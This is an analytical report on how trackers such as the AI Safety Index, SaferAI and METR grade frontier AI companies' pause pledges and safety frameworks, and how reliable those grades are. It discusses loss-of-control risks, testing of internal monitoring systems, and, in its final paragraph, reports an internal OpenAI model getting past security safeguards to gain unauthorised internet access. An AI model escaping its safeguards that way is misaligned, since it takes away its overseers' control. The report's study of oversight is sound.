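In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. The pledge, as METR quotes it, was unusually complete. Meta would pause while it investigated whether other barriers would prevent a catastrophe. If it found none, it would not develop the model further until it had identified adequate safeguards.

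In the April 2026 version of its framework, Meta replaced "Stop" at the critical threshold with "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" at the high threshold with "Deploy with mitigations". The Future of Life Institute describes the first change as the loss of the framework's only hard halt. The second change is smaller than it looks from the labels, because the old policy also called for safeguards at the high threshold until the risk was moderate.

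Meta's old promise covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not automated research, so a model's ability to run a whole research programme would not alone have triggered the stop.

Meta also based its old thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta could have argued that its own model did not uniquely enable the catastrophe. The wording therefore worked rather like a competitor condition, although Meta did not present it as one.

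Meta's new framework adds loss of control to the risks it covers, with two scenarios in which important control mechanisms fail. A model can now reach the critical threshold if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, which is easier to satisfy than uniquely enabling one. Meta also plans to track how autonomous research affects the speed of AI progress, and to assess regularly whether its internal use of models could cause a catastrophe. It will summarise these assessments for the authorities where appropriate.

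Meta is therefore more likely than before to notice that automated research has become dangerous, but less committed to stopping when it does. This is especially awkward at the critical threshold. A model can reach that threshold by posing a risthat Meta cannot mitigate in the planned deployment, yet the prescribed response is to continue with mitigations. Meta might find mitigations for a different deployment, such as access for a few trusted users, but the critical label comes with no instructions for what to do if it can't.

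### xAI: a shutdown but no research threshold

xAI had not updated its framework since August 2025, so there was no pledge for it to withdraw in the period the latest Index covers. In it, xAI says it would "fully shut down the relevant system until we have developed a more targeted response". That contains an action and a rough condition for restarting.

The Future of Life Institute's staff describe the shutdown as a commitment in one grading sheet, but in another they write that xAI "may" temporarily shut down systems where warranted. A reviewer who relied on the first description would think noticeably better of xAI than one who relied on the second.

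In either form, the shutdown seems to apply to a system already in use. METR lists xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment but not among those with conditions for halting development. The reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because xAI has named nobody to act on them. Without a research threshold or test results on research, outsiders can't tell when xAI should consider stopping.

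### "Weakened or voided"

The Future of Life Institute summarises these changes by saying that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached a red line. Axios reported it in similar terms. This is a fair description of the general direction, as all four frameworks require less of the company than an earlier version did. But it groups OpenAI, which still promises to halt at a stated threshold, with Meta, which has deleted the instruction to stop.

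It also overstates the old promises. Meta and OpenAI promised to stop when a model reached a threshold, not when it came close. Anthropic's original pledge took effect when its safeguards fell behind, so Anthropic could have passed every threshold without pausing if its safeguards were good enough.

The grading sheets show that Anthropic and OpenAI explicitly allow themselves to be less strict when rivals are, but they don't support the reviewers' broader comment that all the developers do. Google DeepMind's and Meta's weaker wording applies whatever their rivals do, which is arguably worse, because even a company with no serious competitor would be free to continue.

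Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its panelists share strong concerns about advanced AI. This is a good reason to be careful with words such as "undermined". It matters less for the wording of the pledges, because anyone can compare two versions of a framework and see changes such as Google DeepMind's move from "would" to "may".

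### Support for a pause that everyone joins

In 2026, some of the same companies began to support a joint pause, though their individual pledges were weaker than before. Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too, but no company offered to pause first. The Future of Life Institute objects that every such proposal depends on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under identical, verifiable terms.

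Doubting a solo pause and supporting a joint one are largely compatible positions. If Anthropic is right that stopping alone can increase the total risk, it should want a joint pause, because no careless rival would be left to take the lead. A joint pause is also easy to support as long as nobody expects it to happen. It is hard to tell from public statements which of these reasons explains a company's support. A serious company could be expected to work on the details, such as how inspectors would confirm that a rival's data centre had stopped training.

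According to the Future of Life Institute, the proposals did not define what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would settle disputes. Most of the companies' own frameworks are incomplete on the same points, which would be harder to settle between rivals. If Tarn cannot say which test result should stop its own research, it is unlikely to agree on one with a competitor in another country.

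### What nobody tested

It is also unclear from the frameworks whether anyone has tried to carry out a stop. Among the trackers, the Future of Life Institute came closest to checking, with one survey question about emergencies. It asked companies whether they had tested a rapid return to an earlier version of a deployed model, held a live drill in the past year, or appointed an incident commander with staff on duty around the clock.

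Z.ai, which has published no safety framework, gave the fullest answer. It said it had done all of these things and had also tested withdrawing a model from internal use. OpenAI said it could return to an earlier model worldwide and had done so in 2025, after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Anthropic referred the institute to its published policies. The survey results include no answer to this question from Google DeepMind or Meta.

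OpenAI's example is useful because it really happened, but it was an easy case. Customers got the previous model back, and the company's research could continue as before. Pausing automated research would mean taking a tool away from the people whose work depends on it, possibly for months and with no agreed date for its return.

Companies also reported how fully they had implemented their frameworks. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented everything its policy required for the risks it had detected. Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", and OpenAI said implementation was still in progress. These answers are hard to compare because a company that promises less has less to implement. Google DeepMind's framework no longer mentions a pause, so the company could truthfully report full implementation without having prepared for one.

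No tracker checked whether a company had ever rehearsed stopping a large training run. A rehearsal at Tarn might begin by sending the responsible manager an invented test result of 23 tasks on a Friday evening. Observers could record how long it took someone to give the order to stop, whether the engineers on duty accepted that person's authority, and whether any research agents kept working on machines nobody had thought to include. They could also ask what would happen to the half-trained model and who would sign the decision to restart.

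Anthropic and OpenAI let METR attack their monitoring systems, which shows that companies will sometimes let outsiders test their internal safeguards. A rehearsed pause would need similar access, but the Future of Life Institute could start more simply by adding a survey question about who has the authority to stop a training run, when that person last practised doing so, and how long it took.

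## Would other graders reach the same result?

The simplest way to check a grade is to give the same evidence to other graders and compare their answers. None of the four trackers reports having done this, but their published scores allow some rougher checks. They rated several of the same companies, and SaferAI scored two documents twice. The formula for the AI Safety Index is public, so anyone can calculate how much a single reviewer affects a grade.

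### Comparing the rankings

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both published ratings in July 2025, and five companies appear in both. One uses percentages and the other letter grades, so the scores can't be compared directly, but the rankings of those five companies can.

| Company | SaferAI's score | Rank, SaferAI | Rank, AI Safety Index | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
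| Anthropic | 35% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 22% | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 18% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation, a standard measure of agreement, is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. For *n* companies, it equals 1 − 6*S*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks. Here, *S* is 6.

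- Rank correlation = 1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (5 × 24) = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7

This is fairly good agreement, but five companies are too few to prove much. Of the 120 ways to order them, 14 would match the Index at least this well, so a random ranking would do at least as well as SaferAI's about 12% of the time.

AI Lab Watch gives a third ranking from the same month: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI. Its correlation is 0.8 with the Index and 0.7 with SaferAI. All three trackers put Anthropic first and OpenAI above both Meta and xAI, so other graders using similar criteria would probably do the same. Google DeepMind's position is harder to predict because it came second, third or fourth depending on the tracker.

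### Why Google DeepMind and Meta change places

Ratings of companies' environmental and social records disagree in a similar way. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies that sell such ratings and found correlations between the agencies' ratings of 0.38 to 0.71. They separated three sources of disagreement: scope (which attributes an agency assesses), measurement (how it judges each attribute) and weight (how much each attribute counts towards the total). Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

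The obvious explanation for Google DeepMind and Meta is that the two ratings differ in scope. SaferAI scores only the framework, while five-sixths of a company's overall score in the Index comes from other domains. SaferAI therefore gives no credit for Google DeepMind's much longer research record.

But the graders still disagree when they compare only safety frameworks. In December 2025, the Index's panel gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+. In a paper from the same month, SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher, at 21% to Google DeepMind's 20%.

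The graders probably differ largely because they measure different things. In its December report, the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with a relatively comprehensive framework and the only thresholds based on outcomes, but found that Meta's trigger for safeguards was too high and that it was unclear who made the decisions. SaferAI does not judge the quality of a commitment, so a badly placed threshold could lower Meta's grade from the institute's panel without affecting its SaferAI score.

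Different weights could also reverse SaferAI's ranking of Meta above Google DeepMind. SaferAI's paper uses four equally weighted dimensions, and Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in only one, risk treatment, by 27% to 20%. If risk treatment counted for a third and the other three shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would be slightly ahead. A grader who cared more about safeguards than about committees could defend those weights. The two companies are therefore practically tied in SaferAI's ranking. They are also close in the Index's latest edition, which gives Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C−.

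Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found that an agency with a good opinion of a company on one attribute tended to rate it well on others. The Index's reviewers could do the same, because they know the companies and may grade the same company in several domains. A reviewer who respects Google DeepMind's research might read a vague sentence in its framework more generously than the same sentence in Meta's. The institute could test for this by having some reviewers grade extracts with the company names removed, though experts would recognise many of the passages.

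Mistral, which came last in July 2026, said that the Index's framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report carried by NDTV. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Some of the indicators do fit such models badly, since a company cannot monitor what people do with a model on their own computers. But the objection is much weaker for a pause pledge, because Mistral cannot recall a model once others have copied it, and so has a greater need than its competitors for a rule about when not to release one.

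### Two scores for the same document

In July 2025, the institute gave its panel grading sheets for safety frameworks, with percentages listed under SaferAI's criteria and weights. Three of these sheets cover dimensions that SaferAI scored again for its December paper: the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) and *Risk Governance* (2025). Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have had the same frameworks in force both times, since the institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) sheet from November still lists Anthropic's May 2025 version and OpenAI's April 2025 version.

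| Dimension | Anthropic, July | Anthropic, December | OpenAI, July | OpenAI, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 28% | 26% | 27% | 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 26% | 21% | 34% | 28% |
| Risk governance | 48% | 49% | 38% | 35% |

SaferAI's scores for a single dimension moved by up to six points between the two rounds, although the companies had apparently changed nothing. Rises in some dimensions offset falls in others, so the overall score fell only from 35% to 34% for Anthropic and stayed at 33% for OpenAI. SaferAI may have refined its criteria or noticed passages it had missed, so the changes don't necessarily reflect carelessness. Either way, a five-point gap between two companies in one dimension is too small to mean much. OpenAI led Anthropic by more than that in both rounds in risk analysis, the dimension most relevant to pausing.

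The July sheets also show where Meta's advantage came from. Meta scored 33% for risk identification and Google DeepMind 17%, yet Google DeepMind did better on covering known risks and both scored zero on searching for unknown ones. Those two parts make up 60% of the dimension. On the remaining 40%, which covers modelling how a danger leads to harm, Meta must have scored about 70% and Google DeepMind about 25%. A year later, the Index's reviewers also praised Meta's "strong threat modeling", but the two sets of graders disagreed about how far it made up for the rest.

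Nobody can make a similar comparison for the Index's panel, because its members change between editions. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) lists Jessica Newman of UC Berkeley and Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon among the original graders, and neither was on the panel in July 2026. If five people graded each domain and one were replaced by someone a full letter stricter, every company's score would fall by 0.2. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the scores of the top three companies fell by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07, so replacing one grader could easily have produced or hidden changes of that size.

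### What a more careful grading would involve

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a way for governments, academics and campaigners to grade frameworks. The rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F. They cover whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could tell. The paper grades only five hypothetical frameworks, as an illustration, so it has no ranking to compare with the trackers' rankings.

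Their advice on method is a more useful check. They would prefer more than 20 graders for a survey of experts, although they accept that few people have the expertise and the time. They also suggest reporting the average grade, the variance and the graders' reasons. The Index has at most seven graders, and the institute does not publish the spread of their grades.

The spread matters because very different panels can produce the same average. Tarn, the invented developer, gets a domain score of 2.0 if three reviewers each give it a C, but also if they give it an A, a C and an F. Another panel would probably agree with the three Cs, while the grade from the split panel depends mostly on which reviewers were available.

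The number of graders matters for the same reason. Suppose experts' grades for one company in one domain typically differ from their average by 0.7 points, or about two steps on the scale. The average of five graders would then have a standard error of about 0.31 (0.7 ÷ √5), and the average of 20 about 0.16. Each letter covers only 0.3 or 0.4 points, so a new panel of five would often give a different letter. Comparisons between companies would be more reliable, because a strict reviewer is usually strict with everyone.

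Alaga and colleagues also describe a Delphi study, in which graders first answer alone, then see anonymised summaries of each other's reasons, discuss them and revise their grades. Unlike SaferAI's internal review, this would preserve each grader's initial grade and so show how much they disagreed. But graders may defer to the most eminent participant rather than to the best argument.

The three expect some inconsistency even with a careful procedure. Many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively, and graders may struggle to tell the six grades apart. For instance, the choice between a B and a C depends partly on whether a company's effort appears to match the stakes or fall just short. The Index has more grades, 13 in all, from A+ to F.

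Stelling and colleagues expect a framework that scores high on SaferAI's 65 criteria to also do well on broader rubrics such as this one. That seems likely, since detailed commitments usually make a document clearer and easier to audit. But a company could meet many of the 65 criteria without becoming any more likely to comply with its commitments, and likelihood of compliance is a separate criterion in this rubric.

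According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), a separate UC Berkeley assessment in April 2026 compared four of the same companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, with high-priority risk-management practices for general-purpose AI. It found that they followed these practices to varying degrees, and called for better documentation and controls, including after release. This broadly supports the trackers' view that even the leading companies have gaps. But eWeek reports no scores or order, so its account doesn't show whether Google DeepMind or Meta should rank higher.

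### How few grades separate two letters

OpenAI scored 2.28 in July 2026, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. If one reviewer raised one grade by one step, that grade would increase by 0.3 or 0.4, depending on its place on the scale. The formula divides this increase by the number of reviewers in the domain and then by six, the number of domains. The institute does not say how many reviewers graded each domain, so the table shows three possibilities.

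| Reviewers per domain (assumed) | Effect of one step on the overall score | One-step changes needed for a C+ | Grades OpenAI received in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.017 to 0.022 | 1 or 2 | 18 |
| 5 | 0.010 to 0.013 | 2 | 30 |
| 7 | 0.007 to 0.010 | 3 | 42 |

Each domain had five reviewers, and two of them could have raised OpenAI's grade from a C to a C+ by giving it a C+ instead of a C. Because the published score is rounded, it might have taken three such changes if the exact score was nearer 2.275, or possibly only one if it was nearer 2.285.

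Google DeepMind, at 2.01, is even closer to a boundary. With five reviewers, one or two steps down would have changed its C to a C−. Meta scored 1.32, just above the 1.3 needed for a D+, and two or three steps down would have left it with the D it had in December. OpenAI's fall and Meta's rise, two of the first things a reader would notice in the table, therefore depend on a few close judgements.

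Most of the order would be much harder to change. Google DeepMind is 0.27 behind OpenAI, so with five reviewers, between 21 and 27 of its 30 grades would have to rise by a step for it to catch up. The exception is Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which scored 0.88 and 0.87. Changing one grade by a single step could reverse their fifth and sixth places.

These calculations assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. But a mistake in the staff's summary could affect everyone who reads it. If it led all five reviewers to mark OpenAI one step too low in one domain, the company's overall score would be at least 0.05 too low, more than enough to drop it below a C+.

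### Using the weakest domain

The formula for combining domain grades affects the result far more than any single reviewer does. Anthropic's 2.66 is the mean of its six domain grades, so a B+ for information sharing and a B for governance make up for a D+ in existential safety. If the overall grade were instead a company's lowest domain grade, Anthropic would drop from a C+ to a D+ and tie with OpenAI. Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six companies would fail.

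A good argument for this harsher rule is that strength in one area may not make up for weakness in another. If a company has no workable plan for controlling highly capable AI, publishing the instructions it gives its chatbot does little to reduce the risk from such AI. For someone who mainly wants to know about research automation, a D+ is arguably a fairer summary of Anthropic than a C+.

But the weakest-domain rule discards five-sixths of the evidence, and its result would depend on whichever few reviewers graded that one domain. It would also treat Meta, which scored 1.32, the same as Mistral, which scored 0.33. A company near the bottom would have no reason to improve in any domain except its worst, and for most of these companies that is also the domain where nobody yet knows what a good answer looks like.

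A middle course is to average only Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety, the two domains most relevant to pausing. Because the institute publishes only letter grades for individual domains, this average has to use the lowest score that earns each letter. Anthropic would have at least 2.0, OpenAI 1.8, Google DeepMind 1.5, Meta 0.85 and xAI 0.5. These five would stay in the same order as in the full Index, but on these minimum scores xAI would overtake Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which would have 0.35 each.

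### Errors in the published results

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The difference matters because OpenAI had a C+ in December, so only the C would be a downgrade. Anthropic also has a C+ in the text, but no single rounding rule gives both companies that grade. Anthropic had a C+ in December too, so the most likely explanation is that somebody updated the scores and overlooked a letter. The institute's two-page summary lists OpenAI's grade as a C.

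In another mismatch, the institute writes in its key findings that no company exceeds a C− in Existential Safety, but the highest grade in the table is a D+. The claim is literally true, but a reader would naturally conclude that at least one company got a C−. That grade would put the best company's strategy in the "basic" range of the reviewers' scale instead of the "weak" one.

The report also gives two different reasons why Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received credit without having a safety framework. One sentence attributes the credit to the safety commitments they signed, and another in the same passage attributes it to their dedicated safety teams. Different reviewers may have had different reasons, but a company could not tell from the report how it had earned its D−.

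NDTV's article mistakenly lists DeepSeek as fifth and Z.ai as eighth, the reverse of the institute's table. This order also contradicts the article's earlier statement that DeepSeek was just ahead of last-placed Mistral.

None of these slips changes a score. They matter mainly because many readers will see only a letter and a rank, and OpenAI's letter differs from one page to another.

The panel's published comments suggest a less visible inconsistency. The July edition introduced an indicator on military use of AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all dropped earlier bans on military work, yet according to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers explicitly weighed the issue only for Anthropic. There may be a good reason, such as a reported link between Anthropic's technology and a strike on a school. But comparisons between companies are less reliable when graders apply a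 criterion to only one of them.

Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation. Given the same lack of evidence, the first group might give a low grade and the second a slightly better one.

### Shared evidence

When two trackers agree, that suggests both are right, but how strongly depends on whether they could have made the same mistake. Suppose an assessor reading Tarn's framework has a 10% chance of overlooking the clause that lets it keep training. If two assessors read the document separately, there is a 1% chance that both miss it. If both work from one summary, they will both miss the clause whenever the summary's writer did, so the chance is about 10%.

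The Index and SaferAI are somewhere between these cases. For Safety Frameworks, the panel does its own scoring but works from SaferAI's indicators and evidence. The connection was closer in July 2025, when the grading sheets contained percentages, such as 33% for Meta and 5% for xAI, so reviewers saw a ranking before forming their own. By November, the Future of Life Institute's sheet on risk identification put the frameworks' text beside the EU's Code of Practice, leaving more of the judgement to the reviewer.

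AI Lab Watch contributes less, because its list of safety research is used for only one of the four indicators in Existential Safety. But the three leading companies scored higher than the others in that domain in large part because of their research records, so the list probably had more influence than that share suggests. If the list omitted a type of work that Meta does well, Meta would have lost credit with both trackers.

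SaferAI's material is used in only one of the Index's six domains, so this overlap cannot fully explain the agreement of 0.7 between the overall rankings. The overlap is a bigger problem for pause pledges, because they fall mainly under the domain that the two trackers share.

METR's comparison is a better check on what the frameworks contain because its staff selected their own quotations. As a result, it includes Google DeepMind's passage about approval for large-scale internal use, which the Index's reviewers overlooked. But METR also relies on the companies' own documents, and any tracker that reads only those would give a company credit for a procedure the company described but did not follow.

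The people also overlap. Robert Trager, who joined the Index's panel in 2026, holds a post at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where the rubric's authors worked. SaferAI drew some of its criteria from an earlier expert survey led by Jonas Schuett, one of those authors. Such links are common in a young field and need not bias anyone, but they do mean that these assessors share many assumptions about what a good framework looks like. Agreement among them cannot test those assumptions. A panel of accident investigators or bank supervisors might judge some things more harshly and be untroubled by others.

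### The trackers' own interests

The Future of Life Institute has the most open stake in the results. In 2023, it organised a public letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, and in October 2025, a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. When its chair, Max Tegmark, announced the July 2026 results, he warned that companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", Axios reported. Its largest known donation came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, not from a company it grades.

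The campaign is also part of the Index itself, because one of the ten Information Sharing indicators is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement. This indicator would make up under 2% of the overall score if reviewers weighted everything equally. Still, endorsement is an odd measure of information sharing, since a company could disclose everything about its models and disagree with the institute about a ban.

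The institute's main safeguard is that outside reviewers give the grades. This limits the institute's influence, though its staff still choose the indicators and write the summaries. It also publishes the grading sheets and the companies' survey answers, so readers can see what the reviewers saw. The institute selected reviewers who have no conflicts of interest, but several have strong public positions. David Krueger initiated a well-known statement on extinction risk from AI, and Sneha Revanur's organisation campaigns for regulation. A panel that was relaxed about such risks might grade every company more generously, but this probably wouldn't change the companies' ranking much.

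METR's interest is different. It introduced the idea of safety frameworks, so it has some reason to want them to look widespread and workable, and a table in which six companies have every element does make them look that way. It also needs the companies' cooperation to test their models and attack their internal systems. But it quotes the frameworks and gives no grades, which leaves less room for a favourable judgement. As of 2025, METR said it was funded by donations and had taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some had given it free access to models and computing credits.

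SaferAI rates companies against a risk management system that its founder, Siméon Campos, designed with colleagues. A company that managed risk well by some other method could score badly, and a high score is also an endorsement of SaferAI's approach. SaferAI has a more specific interest in G42's result because it helped G42 write its framework. It discloses this connection and publishes its reasons for every score, so an outsider who suspected favouritism could check G42's 65 scores in an afternoon.

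Zach Stein-Perlman worked alone on AI Lab Watch, so no colleague could overrule him, though he also had no organisation's reputation to protect. As a safeguard, he showed his evidence so that readers could dispute it.

In its 2026 survey, the institute asked companies whether the outsiders who evaluate their models have financial or governance ties to them, or materially depend on them for business. Its reviewers treated payment by developers as a limit on an evaluator's independence. These questions are a good test of independence, and the trackers could answer them about themselves in every edition and say which of the companies they have advised.

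## Do the scores show whether pledges are kept?

Graders can agree and still measure the wrong thing. If a rating reflects how willing a company is to pause, it should fall when the company withdraws its pledge, and highly rated companies should later keep more of their pledges than others. So far the ratings have hardly changed when companies withdrew pledges, and there are too few cases to say whether the ratings predict how companies behave.

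### Grades after the pledges changed

Anthropic and Meta both weakened their pause pledges between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. In February, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with one that depends on being ahead of its rivals. In April, Meta deleted its instruction to stop. Both companies received a better grade in July than in December for Safety Frameworks, the domain that covers pause pledges.

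| Company | Pause pledge between the editions | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weakened | C+ to B− | D to D+ | 2.67 to 2.66 |
| Meta | Removed | D+ to C− | F both times | 1.10 to 1.32 |
| OpenAI | No change | C+ both times | D to D+ | 2.31 to 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Already gone | C+ to C | D both times | 2.08 to 2.01 |
| xAI | No change | D+ to D | F both times | 1.17 to 0.65 |

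None of the three companies that kept their wording on pausing improved in Safety Frameworks, and two of them got a lower grade. Five companies are far too few to suggest that reviewers reward weaker pledges. If the grades had nothing to do with the pledges, the two companies that weakened theirs would still have had the best results one time in ten by chance. But someone who followed only the grades would have had no sign that Anthropic and Meta had changed their pledges.

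Anthropic's grade for Existential Safety also rose, although the evidence for that domain is supposed to include a company's criteria for halting development. OpenAI's grade rose by the same amount without any change to its pledge, so something other than the pledges probably raised both grades.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had already removed the last mention of pausing from its framework by the December edition. Reviewers gave that framework a C+, and the Future of Life Institute did not mention the removal in its December recommendations to the company. In July, the institute asked Google DeepMind to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments", and the framework's grade was one step lower. The lower grade could be a late penalty for the removal, perhaps because Anthropic's change had led reviewers to look for similar ones. However, xAI's grade fell by the same amount with no change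 to its wording on pausing, so a one-step drop is weak evidence of a penalty.

### Why the grades held up

Averaging across domains can explain the overall scores, since each domain counts for only a sixth, but not why Anthropic and Meta did better in the domain that covers the pledge. Reviewers also do a kind of averaging within each domain when they combine four indicators into one letter grade. Suppose a reviewer weights the four equally and treats the pause pledge as a third of the risk analysis indicator. The pledge then makes up a twelfth of the domain grade. If it went from an A (4.0) to an F (0), the domain grade would fall by 0.33, or about one step, and a modest improvement elsewhere in the domain would offset that.

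Both companies improved other parts of their frameworks. In July, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with committing to outside audits, and Meta with giving more detail on how it identifies risks and works out how they could lead to harm. But Anthropic's trigger did not become much more precise. The institute had advised the company in December to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and it repeated the advice in July.

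Staff added both new indicators to Current Harms, so the indicators don't explain these changes. The panel also changed, losing two of its eight members and gaining one, but a stricter or more lenient panel would normally move every company's score in the same direction, and these five companies' scores moved in different directions.

Some reviewers may also have given the old pledges little credit. An expert who had never believed that Anthropic would pause alone learned nothing new in February, and might even have preferred the more candid wording. Nobody outside the institute can check this, because it keeps individual grades confidential. At least one reviewer seems to have valued the old pledge, given the comment that withdrawing it "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute's first recommendation to Anthropic in July was to reverse the change. Its recommendations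 to Meta did not mention the pledge to halt that Meta had deleted, which would make more sense if the panel had never counted on that pledge.

The most likely explanation is that a pause pledge is a small part of a broad grade, and that companies that rewrite a framework change many things at once. A company could therefore drop its pledge in the same revision that adds an audit and expect to keep its grade. The reviewers' comments are a much better guide to such a change than the letter grades.

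### SaferAI's scores before and after revisions

SaferAI has not scored Anthropic's new policy, which came out after Stelling and colleagues closed their assessment. A new score would probably be only slightly lower, because a policy of pausing counts for only 3.25% of the total. Even if Anthropic had earned full marks for the old pledge and got nothing for the new one, its score would drop from 34% to about 31%, and it would still rank second, behind OpenAI.

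The two frameworks that changed while SaferAI was assessing them provide a better test of whether pledges are kept. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised that outside testers would examine its safeguards and that it would notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the August 2025 version, xAI dropped the commitment to outside testing and wrote only that it "may" notify law enforcement.

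Google DeepMind's revision is more directly relevant to research automation. Version 2.0 of its framework gave doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example of substantially accelerating AI research. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates", without a number. It also allows the company to justify a deployment on the grounds that it adds little to the risk competitors already create. This is a competitor condition for deployment, but the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets record none for Google DeepMind.

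Stelling and colleagues marked both companies down on the criteria these changes affected, so SaferAI's detailed scores do fall when a company weakens its text, but its totals barely change. Between July and December 2025, xAI's total went from 18% to 16% and Google DeepMind's stayed at 20%. Anthropic's total changed by a point in the same period with no change to its policy, so even xAI's fall is only slightly larger than what one would expect without a policy change.

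Stelling and colleagues list five changes for Google DeepMind, but they don't include the removal of its sentence about putting development on hold. They may have thought the sentence too weak to matter, since it had said only that a response plan "may" involve a pause. But a reader who relied on that list to follow the company's pause pledge wouldn't have learned that the pledge was gone.

### Late and missing safety reports

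A rating that reacts slowly to changes in wording could still be useful if it showed which companies were most likely to break a promise. There was an early chance to check this in 2025, when Google took three weeks to publish a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI released Grok 4 without the report it had promised in its framework.

SaferAI's first ratings, published the previous October, had ranked xAI last and Google DeepMind well above Meta. Those ratings would have correctly predicted xAI's failure to report on time, but probably not Google's. Two lapses are too few to judge a rating by, and a late report is a small failure compared with continuing to train a model past a threshold.

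xAI's case also involved a threshold. Its February draft contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, according to a footnote in the paper by Stelling and colleagues. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

This is close to what critics of voluntary pledges fear, that a company will exceed its own limit and then delete it. But the thresholds were only in a draft and had nothing to do with automated research, and the order of events does not prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4. Still, Tarn, the invented developer, could do the same in June by deleting its limit of 20 research tasks after the model had completed 23, and its ratings would probably fall very little.

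### What happened to the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked at a much larger set of promises. Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments include having people attack a model to find its flaws, protecting model weights, labelling AI-generated content and reporting publicly on what models can do, but none is a promise to pause.

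The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and had to give a source and a quotation for each score. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest until it reached agreement.

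OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%. OpenAI and Anthropic are one indicator apart, which is not a meaningful difference because the scorers at first disagreed on about seven indicators per company.

The four companies that also appear in the AI Safety Index rank in the same order there, except that Anthropic and OpenAI swap places. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that companies with better grades are also better at showing that they have acted on their promises. But both assessments depend largely on published documents, so the similar order may only mean that some companies publish more than others.

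Wang and colleagues say they measured disclosure. A company got a zero if they could not find evidence that it was doing what it had promised, even if it was. Companies could also score too high. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they make no models that produce either.

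Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the safeguard Tarn's pledge depends on. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the other results. This commitment had three indicators, so the 16 companies could have earned 48 points in total, and an average of 22.9% would mean they earned 11. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, which would leave five for the other two companies that scored above zero. Those two could have earned at most four, because no company got full marks. Some of the zeros may reflect sensible secrecy, since a detailed account of a company's security would help a thief.

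The average of 53.3% is a rough starting estimate of how often AI companies can show that they kept their commitments. The figure for a pause pledge should probably be lower, because most of the White House commitments are easy to keep, and several, such as reporting what a model can do, also help to sell the model.

### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic held back training. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got past its security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI said that the pause came at a competitive cost, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

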